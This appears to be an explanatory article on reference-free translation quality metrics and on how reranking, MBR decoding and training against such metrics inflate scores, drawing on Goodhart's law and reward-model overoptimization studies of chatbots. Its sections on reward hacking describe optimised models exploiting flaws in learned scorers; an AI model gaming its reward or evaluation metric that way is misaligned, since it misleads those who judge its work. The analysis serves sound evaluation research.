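# Reference-free neural metrics in machine translation, and score inflation in systems optimised against them

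## How translations are scored with and without a reference

A reference-free neural metric is a program that scores the quality of a translation using only the original text and the translation. Older automatic metrics also need a reference, which is a human translation of the same passage. Machine translation researchers depend on both kinds because human judges are slow and expensive and new translation systems appear every month. When building systems, developers also use reference-free metrics, known as quality estimation (QE), to filter training data, to train models to score well, and to select the highest-scoring of several drafts. A system built this way will usually score higher on the metric used, and some of that gain may be real. Score inflation is the part of the gain that human judges would not confirm.

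### How people rate translations

Most human ratings in this field come from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly competitions for translation systems and for metrics. In its simplest protocol, direct assessment (DA), a rater gives a translation a single score between 0 and 100. WMT gathered these ratings from 2015 to 2023 for nearly 50 language pairs, mostly from non-experts, according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025).

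Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) demands far more work. A professional translator marks every faulty stretch of the translation, gives each error a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and rates it major or minor. A formula then turns the marks into a score, in its common form

$$\text{MQM} = -5 \times (\text{major errors}) - 1 \times (\text{minor errors}).$$

Two major errors therefore give a score of −10. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Error Span Annotation* that the formula ignores length. If a text and its translation are both duplicated, the score drops to −20 although the quality is the same. They also say an MQM segment costs up to ten times as much as a DA segment.

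In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a protocol introduced by Kocmi and colleagues, annotators mark major and minor errors as in Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), but don't categorise them. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 with the marked errors still visible. In one English–German example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data into a form, and the annotator gave it 70. A translation of a gardening sentence that turned chard into lard got 17. To check the protocol, Kocmi and colleagues re-rated 12 systems and one human translation from WMT23 and compared the resulting ranking with WMT's earlier MQM ranking. ESA agreed with the earlier ranking on 94.9% of the 78 possible pairs, the same rate as a new round of MQM annotation.

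Human ratings are a noisy standard. In that study, two groups of annotators who followed the ESA instructions marked 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment on the same translations. The gap was wider with MQM, where WMT's original annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment and the new ones marked 0.53. ESA was the main protocol at WMT25, and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between annotators ranging from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic.

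One way to reduce disagreement between annotators is to show them several translations of the same document side by side. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) did this and added written descriptions to the scale. A score of 85 or more means that the translation conveys the complete meaning and needs little or no proofreading, while 20 or less means that someone has to translate the text again. With three translations on the screen instead of one, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. This is still a large difference between two professionals, and a metric should not be expected to match one annotator's score on one segment much more closely. In the 2026 score-prediction task, WMT (2026) ranks metrics by how well their output correlates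 with contrastive ESA scores.

All these ratings apply first to segments. A segment may be a sentence or, in recent competitions, a paragraph of around a hundred words. A system's score is the average of its segment scores over the whole test set, and systems are ranked by that average. A metric can therefore be inaccurate at segment level but accurate at system level. If it rates one segment ten points too high and the next ten points too low, both segment scores are wrong, but the errors cancel in the average. Errors that always favour the same system do not cancel, however many segments the test set has.

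### Metrics that need a reference

Lexical metrics compare the words or characters of a translation with those of a reference and ignore the source. The best known is BLEU, an IBM invention of 2001. It takes all sequences of one, two, three and four words in the translation and computes what share of each also occurs in the reference. With $p_n$ for the share of matching $n$-word sequences,

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4},$$

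where BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. A cap on repeats stops a translation from scoring well by using one common word over and over. BLEU pools its counts over the test set before dividing, so its system-level score is not a plain average of sentence scores. A related metric, chrF, matches sequences of characters, which makes it more lenient about word endings.

Lexical metrics need no training on human ratings, so they can be used for languages where such ratings are scarce. At WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues scored Bhojpuri and Maasai with a chrF variant alone, because nobody had established that neural metrics work for those languages. However, a lexical metric treats a good synonym and a plain mistake alike, because neither matches the reference.

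Neural reference-based metrics replace the counting with a trained network. A typical example is MetricX-24, built at Google (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024). It labels three texts "source:", "candidate:" and "reference:", joins them into one string, and uses a large language model to convert the string into a number. A paraphrase of the reference can score as well as a copy because the network compares internal representations of the texts instead of looking for identical words. xCOMET, from the rival COMET family, also takes all three texts, and it marks errors in the translation as well as scoring it.

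### How a trained reference-free metric works

Without a reference, a network of the same general design has to produce its score from only the source and the translation. CometKiwi (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) is the metric that appears most often in work on this subject, and it computes its score in four steps.

1. The program joins the translation and the source into one sequence of word pieces, with a special marker at the front.
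2. A multilingual encoder, a network with earlier training on text in many languages, turns every piece into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the encoder (24 in the usual version) recomputes every vector from all the others, in both languages, so the vector for a Spanish word comes to depend on the English words around its counterpart.
3. The program forms a weighted sum of the vectors from all layers. Training sets the weights, and it can set some to exactly zero and so drop layers that do not help.
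4. The vector at the front marker stands for the whole pair of texts. A small two-layer network, the regression layer, maps it to a single number, the predicted quality $\hat{y}$.

Human ratings come in through training. For each rated translation, with human score $y$, the program computes the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - \hat{y})^2$$

and adjusts the network's weights to make it smaller. Rei and colleagues began with 657,000 DA-rated translations from WMT competitions, in 24 language pairs. In this first phase the network also received references, which served as extra training material. In the second phase it got only sources and translations, with DA or MQM ratings as targets. Some versions learned at the same time to label each translated word as good or bad. For several language pairs without official training data, the team fine-tuned on 500 examples each.

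Later versions of COMETKIWI kept the method and enlarged the encoder. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reports clear gains in correlation with human ratings over the 2022 model. The 2022 model has about 600 million parameters (adjustable weights), and its two successors have 3.5 billion and 10.5 billion, according to *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026).

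Training fits a function to the scores people gave to past WMT translations, without using a definition of a correct translation. The function's predictions can be good for new translations that resemble those, but it also scores translations that don't, with no indication that these scores may be unreliable.

MetricX can also run without a reference. Juraska and colleagues trained the 2024 model, a hybrid, on a mixture of examples with source and translation, with translation and reference, and with all three, so a user who has no reference can leave that field out. Its scores follow the MQM scale with the sign reversed, from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for a terrible one. Training again had two stages. The team first used DA ratings, corrected for differences in how strict the raters were, and then a mixture of roughly four MQM ratings to one DA rating. They kept some DA ratings in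 the second stage because MQM covers only a few language pairs, and training on it alone quickly made the metric worse on the others.

Some kinds of failure are rare in WMT data, so earlier versions had little training on them. The team also added invented examples of these failures to the training data. They included empty strings and fluent sentences on an unrelated subject, both labelled 25, and correct translations without their final punctuation mark, labelled 1. Builders of trained metrics generally have to notice gaps in the ratings and fill them by hand.

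For MetricX-25, Google switched the base model to Gemma 3 and added the names of the source and target languages to the input. Earlier models had to infer the target language from the text. Without that label, a metric can have trouble distinguishing a name that should stay untranslated from a sentence that the system failed to translate. The input also indicates whether the score should follow the MQM or ESA human rating scale.

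### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general language model that receives the source, the translation and written instructions to rate the translation. GEMBA-ESA, the version used at WMT25, follows the ESA form of evaluation. Marmonier and colleagues used a simpler prompt from the same tradition, in which the model has to return a number from 0, for no meaning preserved, to 100, for perfect meaning and grammar.

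An LLM judge differs from CometKiwi or MetricX mainly in that its scoring standard is written in the prompt, where anyone can edit it. Trained metrics learn their standard from hundreds of thousands of ratings, and changing it means training them again. Kocmi and colleagues, for instance, named the target language in their GEMBA-ESA prompt because reference-free metrics sometimes reward fluent text in the wrong language. An LLM judge can also return more than a score. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues tested small open models that produce a score, a list of MQM errors and a corrected translation in one pass.

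The rubric-based judge in *Hy-MT3* (2026) scores translations against references on most of the test sets, and without them on one that has none.

Two LLM judges given the same prompt can still disagree, sometimes by a lot. At WMT25 the organisers had GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A rate the human reference translations. On most language pairs, Command A's scores were about five points lower on average. Human annotators had ranked the Icelandic reference alone in first place, 20 points above the best machine output, but Command A scored it 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. Kocmi and colleagues suspect this is because Cohere did not optimise Command A for Icelandic.

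### One sentence, two translations

An idiom shows how the families differ. Marmonier and colleagues pair the English sentence "That name doesn't ring a bell" with two Spanish versions. The first, "Ese nombre no me suena", is what a Spanish speaker would say. The second, "Ese nombre no toca una campana", is a word-for-word translation that means the name does not play a bell. Suppose the reference is "No recuerdo haber oído ese nombre" ("I don't remember having heard that name"), a sentence invented for this example.

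| Method | Texts it uses | "…no me suena" | "…no toca una campana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, MQM (0 is best) | source, translation | 0 | −5 |
| Lexical: share of matching words | translation, reference | 3 of 5 = 0.60 | 3 of 6 = 0.50 |
| Neural reference-based (0 to 1) | source, translation, reference | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Trained reference-free (0 to 1) | source, translation | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| LLM judge (0 to 100) | source, translation | 95 | 40 |

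Only the word counts in the second row are real. All the other figures are illustrative.

Both versions share three words with the reference ("ese", "nombre" and "no"). The good translation scores higher only because it is shorter, and it still loses two fifths of the available credit because its wording differs from the reference. Full BLEU does even worse on this sentence, giving both versions zero because neither shares a three-word sequence with the reference. This is one reason people compute BLEU over whole test sets.

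The neural reference-based metric's task is easier because the reference shows that the sentence is about remembering a name. The reference-free metric is not given that information, and "campana" is the dictionary word for "bell". The invented scores put the wrong translation slightly ahead because Marmonier and colleagues found that most of the 21 reference-free systems they tested, including trained metrics and LLM judges, tend to favour literal translations of idioms. The two larger versions of MetricX-24 and the largest Gemma judge were exceptions, so the weakness does not follow from the lack of a reference alone.

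### Why do without a reference

The most obvious reason to score a translation without a reference is that there usually isn't one. As Marmonier and colleagues observe, anyone who already had a good human translation would not need a machine translation. References exist mainly for test sets, because someone paid professional translators to write them. A reference-free metric can score any source text and its translation, and requires only computing time. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of how AI systems translate memes, could therefore run CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX-24 on each entry of translated subtitles, all without references, and average the results.

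References can also be bad, or not the best translation available. At WMT25 the human translation reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. When a system translates better than the reference, a reference-based metric can penalise it for every difference between the two. Juraska and colleagues had to replace the Chinese–English references in their evaluation data because the originals were known to be poor. In 2026 the references also became less independent, because those that WMT offers to metric builders are machine translations edited by people or selected by an automatic procedure. A reference-free metric avoids these problems. It also works from the same material as the MQM annotators whose scores it should predict, since they rate translations against the source without a reference.

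A reference is an independent human reading of the source, and without one a metric depends entirely on its own encoder to represent the source's meaning. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that references still help on some measures, including scores of single segments. For their automatic ranking, the WMT25 organisers averaged scores from two LLM judges and CometKiwi, which used no references, with scores from MetricX-24 and xCOMET, which did, reasoning that the two approaches fail in different ways.

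### Metrics as part of the system

A metric that needs no reference can score a translation at the moment a user asks for it, which BLEU cannot do on its own. To use this for reranking, the system generates several candidate translations of the same source, scores each one with the metric, and keeps the one with the highest score. With the illustrative numbers in the table, reranking by the reference-free metric would return the sentence about the bell.

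Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets by without a human reference in another way. Each candidate takes its turn as a makeshift reference for the rest. If $C$ is the set of candidates and $u(y, y')$ is the score a reference-based metric gives to $y$ with $y'$ as the reference, the program keeps

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{y' \in C} u(y, y').$$

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding selects the candidate most similar, on average, to the others. If most candidates use some form of "no me suena", the literal version differs from most of them and is not selected. MBR also selects a candidate with a mistake if most of the candidates share that mistake. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, which makes MBR the more computationally intensive of the two methods.

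LLM judges can also compare candidate translations two at a time. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) ran these comparisons as a round-robin tournament and kept the candidate with the most votes.

Developers now use metrics at three points in building a translation system. Before training, they use them to filter data, and the WMT25 organisers supplied CometKiwi scores for all parallel segments in the training corpora for this purpose. During training, a metric can provide the reward, as in Direct Quality Optimization, a method in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* that uses a reference-free metric in place of human preferences. After training, developers can use a metric to choose the output. Eleven WMT25 teams did this by MBR decoding and nine by quality estimation, and *Preliminary Ranking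 of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores might favour such systems.

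## Why optimising a metric inflates its score

A developer who reranks with CometKiwi and then reports the CometKiwi score of the result has used the same numbers twice, once to pick the translations and once to grade them. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference and give it a formal definition. In ordinary evaluation, a system $h$ turns a source text $x$ into a translation $h(x)$, and a metric $M$ returns an estimate of its quality,

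$$\hat{q} = M(x, h(x), r),$$

where $r$ is the reference, if the metric uses one. Under interference, the translation itself depends on a metric:

$$\hat{q} = M(x, h(x; M'), r).$$

The interfering metric, $M'$, is the one that shaped the output. It may be $M$ itself or a different metric that shares some of $M$'s errors.

Interference is direct when a system uses the metric to choose among finished outputs at test time, as in reranking and MBR decoding. It is indirect when the metric has influenced the system's weights $\theta$, so that the output becomes $h(x; \theta(M))$. This happens when a team filters training data with the metric or uses it as a reward. Both kinds can occur together, as when a team uses CometKiwi to filter its training data and to rerank. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more, and in their experiments MBR decoding distorted them more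 than data filtering did.

### The best of 20 candidates

A small calculation shows where the inflation comes from. Take one source sentence and 20 candidate translations of it. Each candidate has a true quality $Q$, which an ideal panel of judges would report, and metric A gives it the score

$$A = Q + E_A,$$

where $E_A$ is the metric's error. Let $Q$ have variance 1 and $E_A$ variance 3, both with mean 0. Assume also that quality and error are independent and normally distributed. These values are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The score then has variance $1 + 3 = 4$, so its standard deviation is 2, and its correlation with quality is

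$$\frac{\text{Cov}(A, Q)}{2 \times 1} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The system keeps the candidate with the highest $A$. To find its expected score, we need the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is

$$e_n = n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \phi(x)\, dx,$$

with $\phi$ for the density of the distribution and $\Phi$ for its cumulative probability. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version of this formula. For $n = 20$ the integral comes to 1.867. Since $A$ has a standard deviation of 2, the winner scores on average $2 \times 1.867 = 3.73$ points above a typical candidate, where one point is one standard deviation of true quality.

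How much of this is quality? When two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one given the other lies on a straight line, here with slope

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(A, Q)}{\text{Var}(A)} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

The winner's true quality is therefore $3.73 / 4 = 0.93$ points above average, and the other 2.80 points are error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same fraction, $\text{Var}(Q) / (\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(E))$, for reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training.

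The same steps work for any number of candidates. The last column is for metric B, a different metric that is not used to make the choice.

| Candidates | Gain on metric A | True gain | Inflation on A | Gain on metric B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 0.58 | 1.74 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 2.31 | 1.92 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 0.93 | 2.80 | 2.33 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 3.76 | 3.13 |

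Quality keeps rising with more candidates, and in every row a quarter of the metric gain is real, so choosing by a weak metric is still worthwhile here. The highest-scoring candidate is the best available guess at the best translation, and the only error is that the reported gain is too large.

Averaging over a test set doesn't remove the inflation. Metric A's errors average out to zero over all candidates, but on every segment reranking keeps candidates whose errors happen to be high, so the average inflation over a thousand segments is still about 2.80. Running the metric again doesn't help either, because a trained network gives the same text the same score, with the same error. A new human rating of the chosen translation also contains an error, but that error didn't affect which translation was chosen.

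If the variances are known, correcting the metric gain only requires multiplying it by one quarter. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, calls this kind of failure the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule is enough. In translation, though, the variances are hard to know. They have to describe candidates for the same source sentence from the same system, which are probably more alike in quality than translations from 20 different systems. If the variance of quality fell from 1 to 0.5 while the errors stayed as large, the real share of the gain would drop from a quarter to a seventh.

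The normal distribution also has no upper limit, but translation quality does. If several of the 20 candidates are already faultless, their scores differ only because of metric error, and choosing among them cannot improve quality. The share of a metric gain that reflects better translation should therefore shrink as systems improve.

### Metrics that share errors

The obvious remedy is to choose with one metric and evaluate with another. Let metric B be $B = Q + E_B$, where $E_B$ also has variance 3, and suppose the errors of the two metrics correlate at 0.5. The covariance of the errors is then $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. The two scores also have quality in common, which adds 1, so

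$$\text{Cov}(A, B) = 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.$$

The slope of B on A is $2.5/4 = 0.625$, so when A rises by 3.73, B rises by $0.625 \times 3.73 = 2.33$. Someone who trusted B as an outside check would report 2.5 times the true gain.

With independent errors, the slope would be a quarter and B would rise by 0.93, the true gain. Metric B would be no more accurate than before, with three times as much error as signal on any one translation, but its errors would be unrelated to which translation was chosen and would cancel over a test set. A mediocre metric with unrelated errors can therefore be more useful for evaluating a system under interference than a better metric with related errors.

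Pombal and colleagues argue that people who switch to another metric usually leave out this condition, namely that the two metrics have nothing in common beyond their agreement with human judgement. They doubt that it holds in machine translation, where most neural metrics have similar training data and architectures. On the English–Chinese test set of WMT23, they measured the rank correlation between pairs of metrics on translations of the same source. It was 0.75 for COMET and BLEURT, two neural metrics that use references; 0.62 for CometKiwi and the reference-free version of MetricX; and 0.35 for CometKiwi and chrF.

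Such figures don't separate shared errors from shared accuracy, because two good metrics should agree. But they do set a condition. If the errors of two metrics are independent, the correlation between the metrics equals the product of their correlations with quality. A correlation of 0.62 without any shared error would require both CometKiwi and MetricX to correlate at about 0.78 with true quality, among translations of a single source. If they do worse than that, the rest of their agreement is shared error. (The rule is for ordinary correlations and holds only roughly for rank correlations.)

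chrF isn't neutral either, despite its lower figure. It penalises good paraphrases, so it may underrate a system whose output has moved away from the reference's wording because it was optimised against a neural metric. Pombal and colleagues raise this possibility and leave open how much of the disagreement between neural and lexical metrics is real and how much is bias.

### Rare, large errors

So far all errors have followed a normal distribution, in which very large values are very rare. The outcome changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function as $x$ grows. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are fairly large. With such errors, a translation with an extremely high score probably got it from an extreme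 error and need not be better than the rest.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of this. They model the score as true value plus an independent error, and study the expected true value of outputs that score above a threshold $t$. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than usual) and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value falls back to the average over all outputs as $t$ grows, so in the limit selection doesn't improve true value. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper bound, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

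This can happen well before the limit, as a change to the example shows. Suppose, as a crude stand-in for a heavy tail, that one candidate in a hundred contains an oddity that adds 20 points to its score under metric A but is unrelated to its quality. Among 20 candidates, the chance that at least one has the oddity is 18%, and if one does, it is almost certainly chosen. The oddity therefore lowers the expected true gain from 0.93 to about 0.77. Among 100 candidates, the chance is 63%, and the expected true gain falls from 1.25 to about 0.55. A developer who went from 20 candidates to 100 would therefore get much higher metric scores but worse translations on average.

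*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar result. It treats a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and examines how the correlation between measure and goal changes as the measure increases. The correlation weakens very slowly if the discrepancy is normally distributed, but it can become negative if the discrepancy follows a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. Further optimisation then does harm.

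Kwa and colleagues investigated whether the errors of real scoring models are heavy-tailed, using two reward models for chatbots. They scored 30,000 sequences of random word pieces with each model and, with one of them, a further 16,000 texts written by a language model. They also ran an automated search for inputs with extreme scores. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, one was ambiguous, and the search found nothing dramatic. These results are mildly reassuring, but translation metrics could behave differently from chat reward models, and light tails in the total score suggest light tails in the error without proving them.

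All these calculations assume that error and quality are independent, which is one of their weaker points. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this assumption, and their guarantees for light-tailed errors depend on it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to formalise the problem without assuming independence. The assumption looks doubtful for translation. A metric that favours literal wording makes its largest errors on idioms, where literal translations tend to be bad, so its error rises as quality falls.

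### Lucky errors and learned flaws

Goodhart's law is the general name for these effects. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, from Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers.

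The best-of-20 calculation illustrates regressional Goodhart. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects on its error, and only an exact measure avoids this. Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation moves into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Accurate readings in ordinary weather would not reveal this fault. The other two mechanisms are causal, where acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal, and adversarial, where another party exploits the measure for its own ends.

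*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. On translations like those in its training data, a metric's errors are scattered, and reranking a modest number of ordinary candidates mostly selects wordings that happened to score a little too high. Far from the training data, the metric's errors can all be in the same direction.

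Training a system on metric scores is more likely than reranking to find such regions. A metric error that affects only one sentence has little influence on a system that must score well on thousands of others. If a flaw raises the score on nearly every sentence, each training step reinforces the behaviour that exploits it, and that behaviour stays in the weights after training. Suppose a metric gives a small bonus for word-for-word correspondence with the source. Reranking can exploit this bonus only when one of the candidates is unusually literal, but a system trained on the metric could learn to translate literally everywhere.

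The best-known measurements of the two effects come from Gao and colleagues, who worked on chatbots in 2022. Human labels cost too much for the number of tests they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, by best-of-$n$ selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

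At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score, but then it peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used the distance $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from those of the original. For best-of-$n$ and for reinforcement learning, the gold scores fitted

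$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. They found its shape with up to 1,000 candidates and then confirmed it in a new run with up to 60,000.

Independent normal errors cannot produce the fall, because in that model expected quality always rises with the score, though more slowly, as in the table above. Gao and colleagues conclude that there must be other mechanisms, and they attribute the fall, and most of $\beta$, mainly to extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers are usually better in the training data, so the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers that are far too long.

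Gao and colleagues also found that larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and that more training data generally gave higher gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common precaution in reinforcement learning, had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't improve the trade-off, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. They calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model on fresh labels $k$ times along the way adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Retraining reduces the damage from learned flaws but leaves the regressional part unchanged.

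For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 2 for 20 candidates and about 6 for 1,000. Reranking 20 translations is therefore mild optimisation by the standards of that study, although where the peak lies depends on the metric. The gold model is a neural network of the same design as the proxies, so any flaw they share would raise both scores, as with metrics A and B. The experiment may therefore understate the inflation that human judges would have found.

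### How reward models differ from metrics

Borrowing results from chatbots in this way assumes that reward models and translation metrics are much the same. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that they nearly are. Both take a generated text and return a number meant to predict what people would think of it, and both suffer from spurious correlations. Yet in Gehrmann's analysis of papers from 2021 to 2025, citations between the two fields made up less than a tenth of the total.

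To show the effect of this neglect, he ran CometKiwi on a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick which of two translations human raters scored higher. On the hard part of the benchmark, where the two human scores are close, he compared CometKiwi with the two strongest language models.

| Correct choices (%) | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
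| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi, though far smaller and three years old at the time, ranked first for translation into Chinese and almost tied with the best for translation into German. For translation into English, it was right only 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Used as a reward, it would give nearly random guidance on the hard pairs into English. Developers face such close pairs when all candidates come from one good system.

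A translation metric measures one fairly well-defined thing, and its scores are supposed to mean the same in every laboratory, whereas a chatbot's reward model has to cover many tasks and its owner's policies, such as which requests to refuse. Developers also use the scores differently. Choosing the better of two outputs requires only that the scores rank them correctly, but some training methods also use the size of the difference. Gehrmann points out that metrics are often poorly calibrated, meaning that equal differences in score may not reflect equal differences in quality, and that benchmarks based on right and wrong choices don't detect this.

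He recommends that the fields share methods but keep their models separate, citing Goodhart's law. If everyone uses the best available metric as a reward, nobody has an equally good metric left to check the results with. This has already partly happened in machine translation with CometKiwi.

### Whether a reference would help

None of the calculations so far depends on whether the metric uses a reference. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, nevertheless argue that reference-free metrics are worse off in principle. A translation system is, in effect, a function that scores a possible output $y$ for an input $x$, together with a search for the $y$ that scores highest. A reference-free metric is also a function of $x$ and $y$ and nothing else. So it amounts to a translation system itself, and its best possible output is

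$$\arg\max_{y} M(x, y).$$

No competitor can score higher on the metric than the output that maximises it, however good the competitor's translations are. Finding that output exactly is usually impractical, but reranking candidate translations by the metric approximates it and uses only what is available at test time.

The metric Prism-src is itself a translation model, and its score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to a translation. Researchers used the model to produce the translations it rates highest. One German source sentence says that a man isn't ill and only has a mighty "Kater", which can mean a tomcat or a hangover. The optimised output says he has "one powerful cat" and scores −0.4, better than the −1.6 for the human reference, which says he has a hangover.

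A trained metric such as CometKiwi is a less clear case because it learned from human ratings rather than from translating. Deutsch and colleagues also tested COMET-QE, an earlier metric of this type. Reranking German–English candidates raised its score to 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best system at WMT19, and the reranked outputs scored far above the human references. Optimised outputs like these were often of average quality or worse according to reference-based metrics. The study shows that the score is easy to raise, but it had no human ratings of these outputs, so it can't be used to determine exactly how much of the rise was inflation.

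Deutsch and colleagues also claim that a reference-free metric works like a reference-based one whose hidden reference is the translation it scores highest. If this is right, a system that translates better than the hidden reference loses points for differing from it. They tested the claim by using the outputs that maximise each metric as references for BERTScore, a neural metric that measures similarity between texts. The resulting system scores had an average correlation of 0.95 with those from Prism-src and 0.92 with those from COMET-QE. These correlations support the claim less than they seem to, because two metrics that both track translation quality would also agree closely. Deutsch and colleagues also discuss an earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues, which found no sign that similarity to Prism-src's own output led the metric to rank systems too high.

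A real reference helps the metric with the meaning of the source, and it also stays hidden from the system at test time, which limits how directly the system can optimise the metric. Suppose that half of the error variance of 3 in the earlier example depends on the exact wording of the reference, and the other half is the same whatever the reference says. At best, MBR decoding can average out the part that depends on wording and select on the sum of quality and the remaining error, which has variance 2.5. The best of 20 then gains $1.867 \times \sqrt{2.5} = 2.95$ points on the reference-based metric, of which $2.95 / 2.5 = 1.18$ are real. The inflation is 1.77 points, compared with 2.80 for the metric that the system could maximise exactly.

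This is smaller but far from zero, and real MBR decoding falls short of the ideal when the candidates share mistakes. Deutsch and colleagues accept that MBR decoding can bias outputs towards a reference-based metric, but stress that it only approximates the metric's score, whereas reranking can use a reference-free metric's exact score. Pombal and colleagues found clear distortions when they used COMET and BLEURT, both reference-based, for MBR decoding.

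References offer even less protection when a system is trained to maximise the metric. The training data contain references, so the system can learn from the exact score, and any flaw in the metric that it can exploit regardless of the reference will also raise its score on the test set. Pombal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues in which systems trained to maximise BLEURT produced absurd translations with high scores. The problem is older than neural metrics. Gehrmann recalls that when researchers first used word-matching metrics as rewards, their models learned to produce disfluent text that scored well.

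The decisive point for Deutsch and colleagues is that a system that maximised BLEU would reproduce the human reference, which is usually a good translation, while one that maximised a reference-free metric would produce whatever the metric's network scores highest, whether or not it is a good translation. This argument was strong in 2022, and it still holds where human translations are clearly better than machine output. It is weaker where they are not, as in most language pairs at WMT25, because pulling those systems towards the reference would not obviously have improved them.

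## How closely metrics agree with human judges

Researchers evaluate a metric by taking a fixed set of translation systems, collecting human ratings of their translations, scoring the same translations with the metric, and calculating how closely the two sets of scores agree. WMT does this every year for dozens of metrics. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, point out that other researchers adopt the metrics that do best, which then shape the next translation systems.

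### Two measures of agreement

At segment level, WMT25 compared every pair of translations of the same source text and counted how often the metric ordered them as the annotator did, or scored them as equal when the annotator did. It did not compare translations of different sources, which a metric could order correctly just by distinguishing easy texts from hard ones. Most metrics almost never give two translations exactly the same score, so WMT25 also treated small differences in metric score as ties.

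At system level, the older measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the human ratings. It counts each pair as right or wrong, even if the two systems are so close that the human order is little more reliable than chance. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which WMT has used since 2024, instead compares the degree of certainty in the metric's ordering of each pair with that in the human ordering.

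For two systems $k$ and $k'$, a program calculates the difference between their average human scores. It then swaps the two systems' scores on randomly chosen segments and calculates the difference again, typically a thousand times. The share of these shuffles in which $k$ does at least as well as it really did is a p-value, $p^H_{kk'}$. A value near 0 means that $k$ is clearly better, a value near 1 that $k'$ is clearly better, and a value around 0.5 that the ratings don't separate them. The same procedure with the metric's scores gives $p^m_{kk'}$. With $K$ systems, and so $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs,

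$$\text{SPA}(m) = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{k<k'} \left| p^H_{kk'} - p^m_{kk'} \right|.$$

Here is an invented example with three systems, X, Y and Z, and two metrics.

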